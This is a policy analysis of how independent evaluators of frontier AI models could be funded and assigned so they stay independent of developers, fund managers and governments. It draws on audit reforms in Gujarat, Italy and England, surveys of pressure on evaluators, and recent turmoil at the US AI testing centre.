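The higher fee exceeded the old average price by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the factories, taking the samples and analysing them cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work. An average auditor who switched from inventing numbers to taking real measurements would therefore have earned about 5,000 rupees less per audit. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but auditors could also have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. Duflo and colleagues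 expect that many would have done so without rechecks.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of paying auditors from a pool. Its pool also differed from those proposed for AI evaluators, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the factories contributed nothing. The academics who managed it wanted accurate readings, had no stake in the factories, and ran it for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

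### What Gujarat kept

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to 3ie, Duflo and colleagues recommended that the board assign auditors centrally at random, hire outside experts for rechecks, and fix the structure of auditors' pay. They did not list a central pool as a separate recommendation. The board's leaders had approved similar changes in 2012, but the court that had created the audit system had to agree to any change. The reform took effect in January 2015.

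The board built random assignment into the software it uses to deal with factories, so that neither officials nor auditors can decide who audits whom. It also set the fees in advance. Factories must pay a fixed cost for their audits, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the MIT research centre that helped run the experiment. The outside money that had filled the experiment's pool was gone, and factories were paying for the audits again.

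The rechecks did not continue either. When the reform began, J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required auditors' work to be double-checked. In 2019, 3ie found that board officials were still examining the reports themselves and had hired nobody to repeat the measurements on site. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, but no official gave a reason.

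Random assignment lasted. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) summarises an April 2020 order in which the board postponed the year's audits because of the pandemic but kept the random draw. The effect on accuracy is hard to know. The experiment could measure false reports only because somebody went back to the factories to repeat the measurements, and a board that doesn't do this can't calculate the same figure. Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme that the researchers never tested, with assignment and fixed fees but without the rechecks or the bonus.

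Another Indian state came closer to a true pooled fund. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) would have charged medium-risk factories an audit fee of 25,000 or 15,000 rupees a year, depending on their size. The board would then have picked an auditor at random from its own list and paid it at a rate the board set. Odisha never put the plan into practice, according to 3ie. Its officials said they were still following national rules, under which factories in 2019 only had to certify their own compliance. India has since introduced national rules that assign work to registered auditors at random, according to Govindarajan in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

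### Italy changed who chose and left the payer alone

Every Italian municipality must have its budget reviewed by a professional accountant, or by three if it has more than 15,000 inhabitants. These auditors serve three-year terms. They check the accounts, advise on the budget while the municipality is drafting it, and report to the national Court of Auditors. Until the reform, the municipal council appointed them, which in practice meant the mayor did, because the mayor always has a majority on the council. The council could also reappoint an auditor for a second term.

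In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw. Local offices of the interior ministry now pick three names by computer for each post. The first person drawn gets the job, but if they refuse or have a conflict, it passes to the next. About 20% of first picks decline, usually because the municipality is far away. Only more experienced auditors can be drawn for larger municipalities.

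Each municipality kept its existing auditor until that person's term ended, so the draw reached municipalities at different times between December 2012 and the end of 2015, for reasons unrelated to the reform. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this timing as a natural experiment. At each date, it compares municipalities that had just received an auditor chosen by the draw with those still waiting for one, using the accounts of 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

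The draw broke many ties between auditors and mayors. Reappointments fell from 57% to 1%, and the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from about 31% to less than 1%. The share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The average journey from the auditor's home to the municipality rose from 17 minutes to more than an hour.

The municipalities' finances improved at the same time. Net surpluses rose by about 8%, or €16 per inhabitant, and debt repayments by about 9%. Both changes began in the drawn auditor's first year and lasted through the three-year term. Municipalities did not cut spending, but they collected over 20% more property tax on homes their owners did not live in, mostly by taxing buildings that had previously escaped the tax. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had been tolerating tax evaders for political reasons and could no longer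 do so.

The improvement was larger where the old auditor was more likely to have been too close to the mayor. In municipalities where police had investigated corruption, debt repayments rose about four times as much as elsewhere. Italian municipalities also sometimes run up debts outside their approved budgets, which auditors are supposed to help uncover. After the draw, the amount of this debt that municipalities acknowledged and repaid rose by 27% in places with corruption investigations and fell by 5% in the others. Most likely, the drawn auditors exposed old debts where there was most to hide and discouraged new ones elsewhere.

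Under the old system, mayors picked their auditors. A mayor's term lasts five years and an auditor's three, so some mayors spent part of their term with an auditor their predecessor had picked. Vannutelli also found that municipalities ran larger deficits and repaid less debt when the current mayor had picked the auditor. The draw's effect on the surplus was about twice as large as this difference, and its effect on debt repayment was more than four times as large.

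The municipality paid its auditor under the same rules before and after the reform. The notice of appointment sets the auditor's pay for the whole term, and national rules set a minimum and maximum based on population, so the mayor has little discretion. Changing who selects the auditor can therefore matter even when the assessed party still pays, at least if somebody else largely fixes the fee.

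The prospect of repeat work seems to have been part of the reason. The reform had larger effects where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could still hope for a second, than where the auditor had already served both terms allowed. That fits the argument that the prospect of future fees encourages auditors to shade their findings. But it was not the whole explanation, because the gains also varied among the drawn auditors, who all had equally little prospect of choosing to return. In small municipalities the gains came mostly from auditors who were new to municipal work. They were also larger where the drawn auditor lived at least an hour away.

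Large municipalities fought the change. In December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, they won back the power to appoint the head of their auditing committee. The other members are still chosen by draw. The episode suggests that these municipalities cared a good deal about choosing their auditors, even though they had been paying them all along.

### A second study of the Italian reform

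Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* and reached nearly the opposite result. They found that after the draw, reported budget surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per inhabitant and municipalities failed more of the official tests of financial health. They interpret this as good news, arguing that the finances had been bad all along and that independent auditors stopped municipalities from hiding this.

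Researchers checked municipal accounts for invented figures using Benford's law. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, and people who make up figures tend to miss this pattern. Nationally, assigning auditors by lot made no difference to how well the accounts fitted the law. In the Centre and South, where 65% of auditors had been reappointed before the reform, compared with 46% in the North, the accounts fitted it better afterwards. This is reasonable evidence of greater honesty, but it is indirect, because accounts can depart from the pattern for innocent reasons.

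The fall in surpluses looks less certain. Barone and colleagues included municipalities in Italy's five autonomous regions, which set their own fiscal rules and were not covered by the reform. Vannutelli left those municipalities out for that reason and, after repeating the Dublin analysis, concluded that including them most likely explained the disagreement.

Barone and colleagues' own calculations support this explanation. Surpluses in municipalities under the draw fell by €49 to €86 per inhabitant compared with those in the autonomous regions. Compared with municipalities that adopted the draw at a different time, the change ranged from a fall of €12 to a rise of €13. Without a few extreme values, the overall fall also shrinks to between €9 and €15. Among municipalities with more than 15,000 inhabitants, reported surpluses rose by €23 to €36.

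Vannutelli's estimate is the more convincing of the two for municipal finances. The Dublin team's idea that reporting became more honest may still be partly right, since Vannutelli's figures on hidden debt point in the same direction. More honest reporting would lower a reported surplus, while better management would raise it. Neither study could separate the two effects because, unlike in Gujarat, nobody did repeat audits on a sample.

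### Managers or investors in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter already knows the truth. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up an experimental market, varied who could hire and fire the auditor, and directly counted how often auditors gave up their independence. Violations were less common when investors held this power instead of the company's managers.

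This result supports the Italian one, and it comes from a setting where nothing else about the auditors changed. But a laboratory cannot reproduce years of dealings with one client. The experiment also compares two interested parties, since the investors were the ones who stood to lose from a false report.

### Assignment, rechecks and payment taken separately

| Arrangement | Who chose the auditor | Where the fee came from | Independent rechecks | What changed |
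|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment, 2009–10 | Researchers, by lot | A pool of research money | 20% of readings | False compliance down about 80% |
| Gujarat after 2015 | Software, by lot | The factories, at a fixed rate | None on site by 2019 | Unknown without rechecks |
| Italy after 2012 | A computer draw | The municipality, within national limits | None added | Reappointments down from 57% to 1%, finances probably better |
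| Laboratory market | Investors instead of managers | Not the point of the comparison | The experimenters knew the truth | Fewer violations of independence |

Central assignment has the best support of the three. Italy changed how auditors were assigned nationwide while keeping the payer the same, and the laboratory result is consistent with the Italian findings. But the Italian studies measured the health of public finances, which does not show whether audit reports became more accurate. The draw also brought in thousands of new auditors, so part of the effect came from who they were, not from their no longer depending on the mayor's favour.

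The evidence on rechecks is thinner but encouraging, and comes from one part of the Gujarat experiment, where auditors improved after a client's readings had been checked. Rechecks also made it possible to calculate the 80% figure, so a fund without them would have trouble showing that it worked. Repeating a standard test on the same AI model is probably easier than sampling a chimney ten days later. Rechecking a judgment about a developer's safety culture would be much harder, since two careful evaluators could disagree even if both reported honestly.

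A pooled fund would change the size of the fee, what the fee depends on, and whose money it is, all at once. In Gujarat, the fee had to rise before honest work made sense, and the second-year jump suggests that paying for accuracy helps. No study here varied only the source of the money. An experiment could do so by assigning every evaluator at random and setting the same fee for all of them, with the assessed companies paying half of the evaluators directly and a pool paying the rest.

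So far, the evidence for taking the choice of evaluator away from developers is stronger than the evidence for no longer having them pay. Legislators could take away the choice without creating a fund. Under the licensing schemes now appearing in American law, a state agency could assign a licensed evaluator to each developer and set the fee, much as Gujarat has done with auditors since 2015. A pooled fund might still be useful because it could pay for rechecks, which Gujarat's board never arranged, and would make it harder for developers to pay evaluators extra on the side.

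Random assignment would be harder to copy because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year, and more than 20,000 accountants signed up for the Italian draw. In a yearly draw among five equally qualified evaluators, a developer would have a 20% chance of getting the same one again, compared with about 1% in Italy. Repeat assignments made by chance don't reward leniency, but they do let evaluators and developers become familiar with each other, and the Italian results suggest that distance between auditor and client has some value.

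Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment should probably last longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books. The same is probably true for AI evaluators.

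## How evaluators come to depend on the fund's manager

Unlike the researchers who ran the pool in Gujarat, the manager of a permanent fund for AI evaluation would have a budget to defend and contributors to keep on good terms with. The manager would also hold most of the powers that developers now have over evaluators.

### What the manager would control

Before any test begins, a fund manager has to decide which organisations may apply for work and which models, risks and methods each evaluation will cover. It also sets the fee or compares bids. When the work is done, it judges whether the report is good enough to pay for, and later whether the same evaluator should get another assignment. A developer can do most of this today, but only for its own models.

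In *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, Eckhard and Jankauskas (2018) examined how much influence member states and the organisations' own administrations could have over evaluations in 24 United Nations organisations. They counted four resources: power over the agenda, control of staff and budgets, access to the results, and access to the evaluators. The manager of a pooled fund would hold the first two almost completely and probably much of the others. The study measures potential influence, though, which a manager may never use.

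In the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the body that licenses evaluators would also house the fund manager and review samples of evaluators' work. It would rate each sample as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments for a time and could lose its licence. The fund manager would consider the reviews when assigning work, and the members of its assignment committee would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest. These safeguards make it harder for one official to punish an evaluator, but a poor review would still threaten the evaluator's current income, next contract and right to work.

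The manager might also be the only buyer. If a single fund pays for every evaluation, an evaluator that upsets the manager could lose all its income. With five equally large clients, it would lose at most a fifth by upsetting one of them. An organisation with other income, such as METR's donations, would be safer. A fund could reduce dependence by leaving room for philanthropic or government-funded evaluations.

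### Adding the manager to the model

In the earlier model, an evaluator shades its report by b = L/k, where L is what a favourable report protects and k is how fast the cost of shading rises. Now b is positive when the report is kinder to the developer than the evaluator's honest view, and negative when it is harsher.

The manager adds one term, which depends on two things. R is the income and standing that the manager controls, measured in the same way as L. The other, w, is the manager's own leaning. It equals 1 if the manager wants lenient reports as strongly as a developer does, −1 if it wants harsh ones equally strongly, and 0 if it doesn't mind either way. The evaluator now picks the b that makes this expression as large as possible:

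L × b + R × w × b − (k/2) × b²

By the same reasoning as before, the evaluator stops at:

b = (L + R × w)/k

In the earlier example, L was 2, k was 10 and shading was 0.2. If the fund again removes three quarters of the developer's hold, L falls only to 0.5 because the developer still controls access. If the manager gains exactly what the developer lost, R is 1.5. Shading then falls to 0.05 under a neutral manager, returns to 0.2 under one that wants leniency as much as the developer did, and reaches −0.1 under one that is equally keen on harshness. With these figures, the fund is never worse than the old arrangement and is usually better.

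The result changes if the manager is the only buyer. For an evaluator that used to have five such clients, R is 7.5 instead of 1.5. A manager that leans towards leniency only a fifth as strongly as a developer is then enough to bring shading back to 0.2. How much income the manager controls can therefore matter as much as how neutral the manager is.

A manager might prefer leniency because developers pay the levy and complain about it, or because a bad report on a model that passed last year would embarrass the scheme. It might prefer harshness because people would blame it more for a disaster it missed than for a release it delayed, and because evidence of danger helps justify its budget. It may also want things that the formal model leaves out, such as cheap, punctual reports that use its favourite tests. These preferences don't push b in either direction, but they still affect what evaluators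 look for.

Rechecks are one reply to the objection, because they raise k. They work less well if the manager orders them and decides how to act on the results. An evaluator then has much more reason to fear a recheck that exposes leniency the manager dislikes than one that exposes harshness the manager wants. For rechecks to reduce dependence on the manager, someone else needs to control them, with money the manager cannot withhold.

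### How often commissioners press evaluators

Some evidence about how people who commission evaluations behave comes from public policy. Governments and charities hire evaluators to judge whether a programme works, and researchers in several countries have asked these evaluators whether anyone tried to change their findings. *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared surveys from the United States, Germany, Switzerland and Britain. In all four, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the evaluation.

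| Country | Evaluators who answered | Reported pressure | What counted as pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 905 | 42% | Pressure to misrepresent findings |
| Germany | 132 | 79% | Influence in a negative sense, much as in Switzerland |
| Switzerland | 123 | 50% | Influence in a negative sense, defined as pressure |
| Britain | 173 | 83% | Official involvement in the research questions, too much contact, or requests for substantial changes |

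The sample sizes and rates come from Sager (2019), in *Wissensbeschaffung in der Bundesverwaltung*, a presentation to Swiss federal officials. The British rate, which looks the worst, is hard to compare with the others. It appears to count everyone who reported at least one of the three kinds of involvement in the table, and a department that helps write the questions for research it pays for has not necessarily done anything wrong. The German rate is more worrying, though it rests on a small group. Pleger and colleagues suggest that Germany's strong state tradition may explain it, and they found that German evaluators were no more likely than the others to give in.

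The largest survey, Morris and Clark's *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (2013), drew a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, of whom 37% replied. Of those who had faced pressure, 70% had faced it more than once. Usually they were pressed to make results look better than they thought they were. In nearly 40% of cases, the evaluators believed that the person pressing them knew this was misrepresentation. Evaluators said the pressure led to a misleading report in 16% of cases.

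In the Swiss survey, commissioners most often asked evaluators to reword individual sentences that passed judgment, and least often to make the results look more negative (Pleger and Sager 2016, *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz*). In *Don't tell me cause it hurts*, an article on the same survey, Pleger and Sager add that 60% had been asked to distort the content of their results. According to Sager's figures, 73% of the external evaluators who were pressed to change more than the wording reached a compromise, 14% refused and 5% made the changes.

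Many respondents described subtler pressure than an outright demand. Clients kept changing questionnaires and drafts, specified whom to interview or leave out, or mentioned how other evaluators had handled the same problem. Some evaluators thought their clients meant no harm and knew little about research. One pointed out that Swiss federal contracts let the client block publication, which gives it less need to influence the text. A fund manager that could decide whether a report came out would also have less need to influence it.

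Clients may not recognise the pressure they put on evaluators. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, cite a survey in which Swiss clients were often unaware that evaluators felt pressed. In their own survey of American clients, those who were dissatisfied with an evaluation made more potentially destructive attempts to influence it. This is only a hint, because they received just 62 usable replies to more than 55,000 emails. They also warn against treating all influence as harmful. A client that corrects a factual error improves a report, and the evaluator's independence suffers only when the client's input distorts the interpretation.

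These surveys are good evidence that whoever commissions an evaluation can press the evaluator, repeatedly and with some success, but much weaker evidence that a fund manager would want to. People who commission policy evaluations often run the programme under review or answer to the minister who launched it. This puts them in the position of a developer that pays its own evaluator, which probably explains why they so rarely ask for harsher findings. A fund manager would not own the models and so would have no product to protect.

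### Influence through the choice of questions

Much of a commissioner's influence may come before the evaluator starts writing. In *Evaluation under contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, asked academics about research they had recently done for British government departments. The group received 204 replies to 357 emails, and looked separately at how departments chose the research questions, supervised the work and commented on the draft.

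Pressure was most visible at the end of the process. About half of the academics said the department had asked for changes to the draft that affected how they interpreted their findings or how much weight they gave them. Of these, 20% made the changes, 74% reached a compromise and 5% made none. But the academics who had faced such requests were no more likely overall than the others to have written a report that supported the policy. Many said they had changed the wording but not the substance.

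Who set the research questions made a much larger difference. The share of reports that supported the government's policy was 23% when the academics set the questions, 50% when the department set them, and 57% when the two worked on them together. This was the only stage at which the group found a strong statistical link between official involvement and supportive reports. One interviewee said the department had made clear that "the purpose of the report was to show that the programme was cost effective".

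The link does not prove that departments distorted the results. They may have written precise questions for programmes they already understood and that worked well, and left academics to explore the troubled ones. The academics also had a reputation for independence to protect, which may have affected their accounts. The survey left out researchers at commercial firms, who may depend more on government contracts, because they did not answer the group's early approaches.

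Even so, the result suggests a risk in the design of a fund. If the manager orders tests of whether a model helps a novice build a biological weapon, but not of whether it deceives its operators, an honest evaluator could give a clean report on a model with a serious fault. Fixed fees and a random draw would not prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks need evaluating and separate standards bodies decide how, so that neither the manager nor the evaluators write the rules they apply. This would reduce the manager's control over what reports cover. Evaluators would also submit their own test plans, but they would write them to win the manager's approval.

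The LSE group points to another protection, officials who specialised in managing research. They often stood between the academics and the policy staff, and some academics saw them as allies against pressure from above. A fund could copy this by separating the staff who supervise evaluations from those who negotiate with contributors. This lowers w for the people an evaluator deals with day to day but leaves R unchanged.

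### Experts who knew only who had hired them

None of the surveys can measure how much a report would have differed if someone else had commissioned it. The psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who advise courts on how dangerous an offender is.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment with 118 experienced experts. Researchers offered them a two-day training workshop, and in return the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. The experts came back some weeks later, met a real lawyer and scored offenders on standard risk scales. The researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution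 and others for the defence, but every expert received the same four files.

Among the 108 experts in the analysis, those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though not every expert showed the bias. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side made no difference. Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns, but nobody thinks they are one.

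The experiment is closer to AI evaluation than the surveys are, because the experts used set scales with written rules. It suggests that standard tests do not protect a report from the wishes of the person who ordered it, at least when applying the tests takes judgment. There is little room for such influence when a computer counts how many problems a model solves, but much more when a person decides whether a model's strange behaviour amounts to deception.

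But the experts knew which result each side wanted, whereas evaluators working for a fund may have no such preference to favour if the manager doesn't show one. However, officially neutral employers may still have a preference. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* compares how experts report the results of a scale that predicts whether sexual offenders will reoffend. Defence experts favoured ways of reporting that made the risk look low, and prosecution experts favoured those that made it look high. Experts employed by state agencies tended to report as the prosecution's did. This doesn't show that the agencies caused the pattern, since they may attract people who already think that way, but it is a reason not to assume that public employment produces neutral reports.

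### The American plan to assign credit ratings

The United States came close to creating a manager of this kind in 2010. The Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, under which a board mostly of investors' representatives would have chosen the credit rating agency to give each new issue of packaged debt its first rating. The issuer would still have paid. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required a study first. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had to examine whether a utility or an industry body could assign the agencies, and then introduce the system unless it found that another would serve the public and investors better.

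Supporters of the plan argued that issuers could not shop for a high rating if they could not choose their agency, and that smaller agencies would win work that usually went to the largest. Opponents feared that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would compete less on quality, that investors would assume assigned ratings were officially approved, and that the board would have no agreed way to measure accuracy.

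The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) left the argument open and mainly recommended a public discussion. It was a staff study, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013. According to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, one panel discussed an assignment system, and the others discussed unsolicited ratings and alternatives to payment by issuers. The SEC has not introduced the assignment system, so the plan offers arguments about central appointment but no results.

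The disagreement over accuracy matters for AI evaluators. A board that gives more work to the most accurate rating agencies rewards good ratings, but every agency then has to satisfy the board's definition of accuracy. The board can eventually check ratings against defaults, but an AI fund would often have no equivalent objective measure. Its scores, and therefore the evaluators' income, would depend more on the manager's opinion.

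Assigning work by lot addresses this part of the problem directly, because an evaluator cannot gain work by pleasing the manager or lose it by writing an unwelcome report. In the model, R falls sharply. But a careless evaluator gets as much work as a careful one, unless rechecks lead to its removal from the draw. The manager also still decides who may enter the draw. That power is modest when thousands of accountants are eligible, as in Italy, but with five AI evaluators the threat of exclusion would be serious. The threat would be less serious if a separate body kept the list and had to give reasons for removing anyone, subject to appeal.

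### Low fees and late audits in England

Council audits in England show what can go wrong even when a central appointer has no obvious wish to distort the findings. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a non-profit company created by the councils' national association, chooses the auditors for nearly all English councils and sets the fees. The councils pay the company and the company pays the audit firms, much as in a pooled fund. A council may opt out and appoint its own auditor, but very few do.

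In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, who had reviewed the system for the government, concluded that fees were at least 25% too low for the work required. Two fifths of the audits for 2018–19 had missed their deadline. By the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts, auditors had finished only five of 467 audits. Low fees were only one cause, since regulators were also demanding more work from auditors and the firms were short of qualified staff. But when the company awarded its next round of contracts, it had to raise total fees by about 150%.

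A manager that buys for a whole sector can push the price down, partly because its contributors welcome a smaller bill, and it may not notice the damage until firms stop bidding. The complaint in England was about this problem, rather than auditors writing what the appointing company wanted to read. Even if w in the model were zero throughout, an audit that arrived two years late, or not at all, would still leave the public without a check.

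Low budgets may also make findings more favorable. The LSE group cites earlier work on health policy evaluations, in which departments' limits on budgets, time and methods led researchers to rely on satisfaction ratings and service providers' comments, which tend to be more favorable than the results of a controlled trial. In the group's own survey, 47% of the academics agreed that keeping costs down played too large a role in the research that government bodies wanted, and 23% disagreed. An AI fund that paid only for a few days of automated tests would probably get similarly favorable results, even if nobody asked for them.

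Fixed fees partly solve this problem. If an evaluator knows its payment in advance, and the manager can't reduce it after reading the report, the manager loses one way to punish an unwelcome finding. The fee can still be too low, so someone other than the manager should probably check it against the actual cost of the work. Milestone payments of the kind Kalkar and colleagues suggest need the same care. They would make acceptance depend on whether the evaluator was qualified and had followed its approved plan, which makes it harder for the manager to reject a report because of its conclusions.

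Long terms also protect an evaluator, because the manager can't easily drop it halfway through. Kalkar and colleagues describe a version of this at the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its platforms. A trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees who serve fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a contract. Unless the rules forbid renewal, an evaluator still has to worry about it near the end of a term. Long contracts also don't help if the price is wrong. England's ran for five years, so firms that had bid too low were stuck with their prices.

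### When developers run the pool

An industry body may be the quickest way to create a fund, since it needs no new law, but it also gives developers a way to regain the powers they were supposed to lose. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that their fund could grow out of the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023 with a little over $10 million from its member companies and philanthropists. The AI Safety Fund gives grants for safety research, including new ways to test models, and does not assign evaluators to developers.

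Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund's original management as a precedent because an independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Meridian has since closed, and the Forum now runs the fund itself. Nothing suggests that the companies have used it to favour friendly researchers, but an evaluator seeking a grant would now apply to an organisation that the largest developers created and pay for.

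No single developer would control such a pool, which is an improvement on each developer hiring its own evaluator. A company that received a bad report would have to persuade its competitors to punish the evaluator, and they might be pleased to see the report published. But all the companies would benefit from narrow, cheap tests and from a rule that evaluators publish only summaries. In the model, w would probably be small but positive, and R could be large if nobody else paid for evaluations.

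Appointing independent managers removes only part of the contributors' influence. Kalkar and colleagues make this point about the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board relies wholly on the company to add more. Voluntary contributors to an AI fund could likewise reduce their next payments without changing its rules. A levy set by law would prevent this, since a developer that disliked the fund's evaluators would still have to pay.

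Another solution is to bring in a funder that wants the opposite. The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, is funded jointly by the Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor manufacturers. Stricter limits on exhaust fumes cost the manufacturers money, while the agency needs research that will stand up when it defends its limits in court. According to Kalkar and colleagues, separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. In the model, the two funders' leanings pull w in opposite directions, so w ends up near zero if the funders have similar weight.

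The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s, when manufacturers and others disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, partly with industry money, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original result. One case cannot prove that the design always works, but a captured institute would have found this result hard to publish.

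The balance lasts only while both sides keep paying and disagreeing. If the public half of the funding ended, the institute would depend on the manufacturers alone, and in July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its own research office. An AI fund could spread this risk by adding funders that lose money when a model causes harm, such as insurers or the large companies that build products on it. They would want stricter tests than the developers would, and have a reason to keep paying under any government.

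## Political pressure on evaluators under public control

A levy set by law is the most dependable way to fund a pool, but it involves the government. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and the new American licensing laws already give government agencies a say over who may evaluate. Politicians would gain ways to pressure evaluators that no developer has.

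### Five channels of pressure

A government can put pressure on an evaluator, or on the manager who pays it, in five ways: appointing and dismissing leaders, setting the budget, deciding whether a report is published, choosing what to test, and placing the evaluator under an office that instructs it and sees its results first. A dedicated levy is a charge that developers must pay by law and that can be spent only on evaluation, so the legislature doesn't have to vote for the money every year.

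| Channel | What a government can do | Would a dedicated levy close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Replace a director who brings unwelcome results, or pick a loyal one | No. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would help |
| Budget | Cut the money or threaten to | Partly. The yearly vote goes, but somebody still sets the rate and approves the spending |
| Publication | Delay a report or block it | No. A legal duty to publish by a deadline would help |
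| Choice of tests | Steer evaluators towards rivals or away from awkward risks | No. A separate standards body would help |
| Reporting lines | Give instructions and see results before anyone else | No, though a fund outside government has fewer superiors |

A levy might weaken the other channels a little, because a director who doesn't have to ask for next year's money has one less reason to please a minister. But it doesn't protect a director whom the minister can dismiss at any time. In the earlier model, R stands for the income and standing that the manager controls, and a politician can hold the same power over the manager. A levy removes the politician's control over income but not over the manager's job.

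Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts, and from the funding restrictions and salary caps that government agencies face. They argue that the body need not be governmental, and point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also list political and ideological conflicts among the topics that need more research.

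### The American testing centre

The United States already has a public evaluator, and its recent history involves all five channels. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is publicly funded and has no levy.

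In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a spokesman on Fall's selection, but the only explanation it reports for dropping Burns is that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

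The reported motive for Burns's removal rests on unnamed sources. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post wrote that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed its feud with the company. The timing is consistent with that motive, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. There was also a more respectable reason to hesitate over Burns, because he would have been testing the models of a company he had just left. Agencies usually handle such conflicts by having the director step aside from the relevant cases.

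Fall left in July, after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, but the administration did not disclose why he had resigned, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). He cited press reports, though he also wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. The evidence that Burns was pushed out is fairly good, but the evidence that Fall was is thin. NIST's director has since run the centre as acting head, and in early November it still had no permanent leader.

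In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Journal. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work on the record and said the entire administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

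NIST nevertheless released two assessments in July, both of Chinese models. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on the 17th, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute, came out on the 23rd. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

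The centre still publishes research, contrary to a common claim, but its reports on particular models have become scarce, and those released after the reported order concerned Chinese models. In October the centre and two security agencies issued guidance on what developers should do when AI agents break the rules set for them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the centre and published. NIST's news list includes a draft guide to evaluating how much AI helps its users, open for comment until February 2027, but no assessment of a particular model after July. The list omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so it isn't conclusive.

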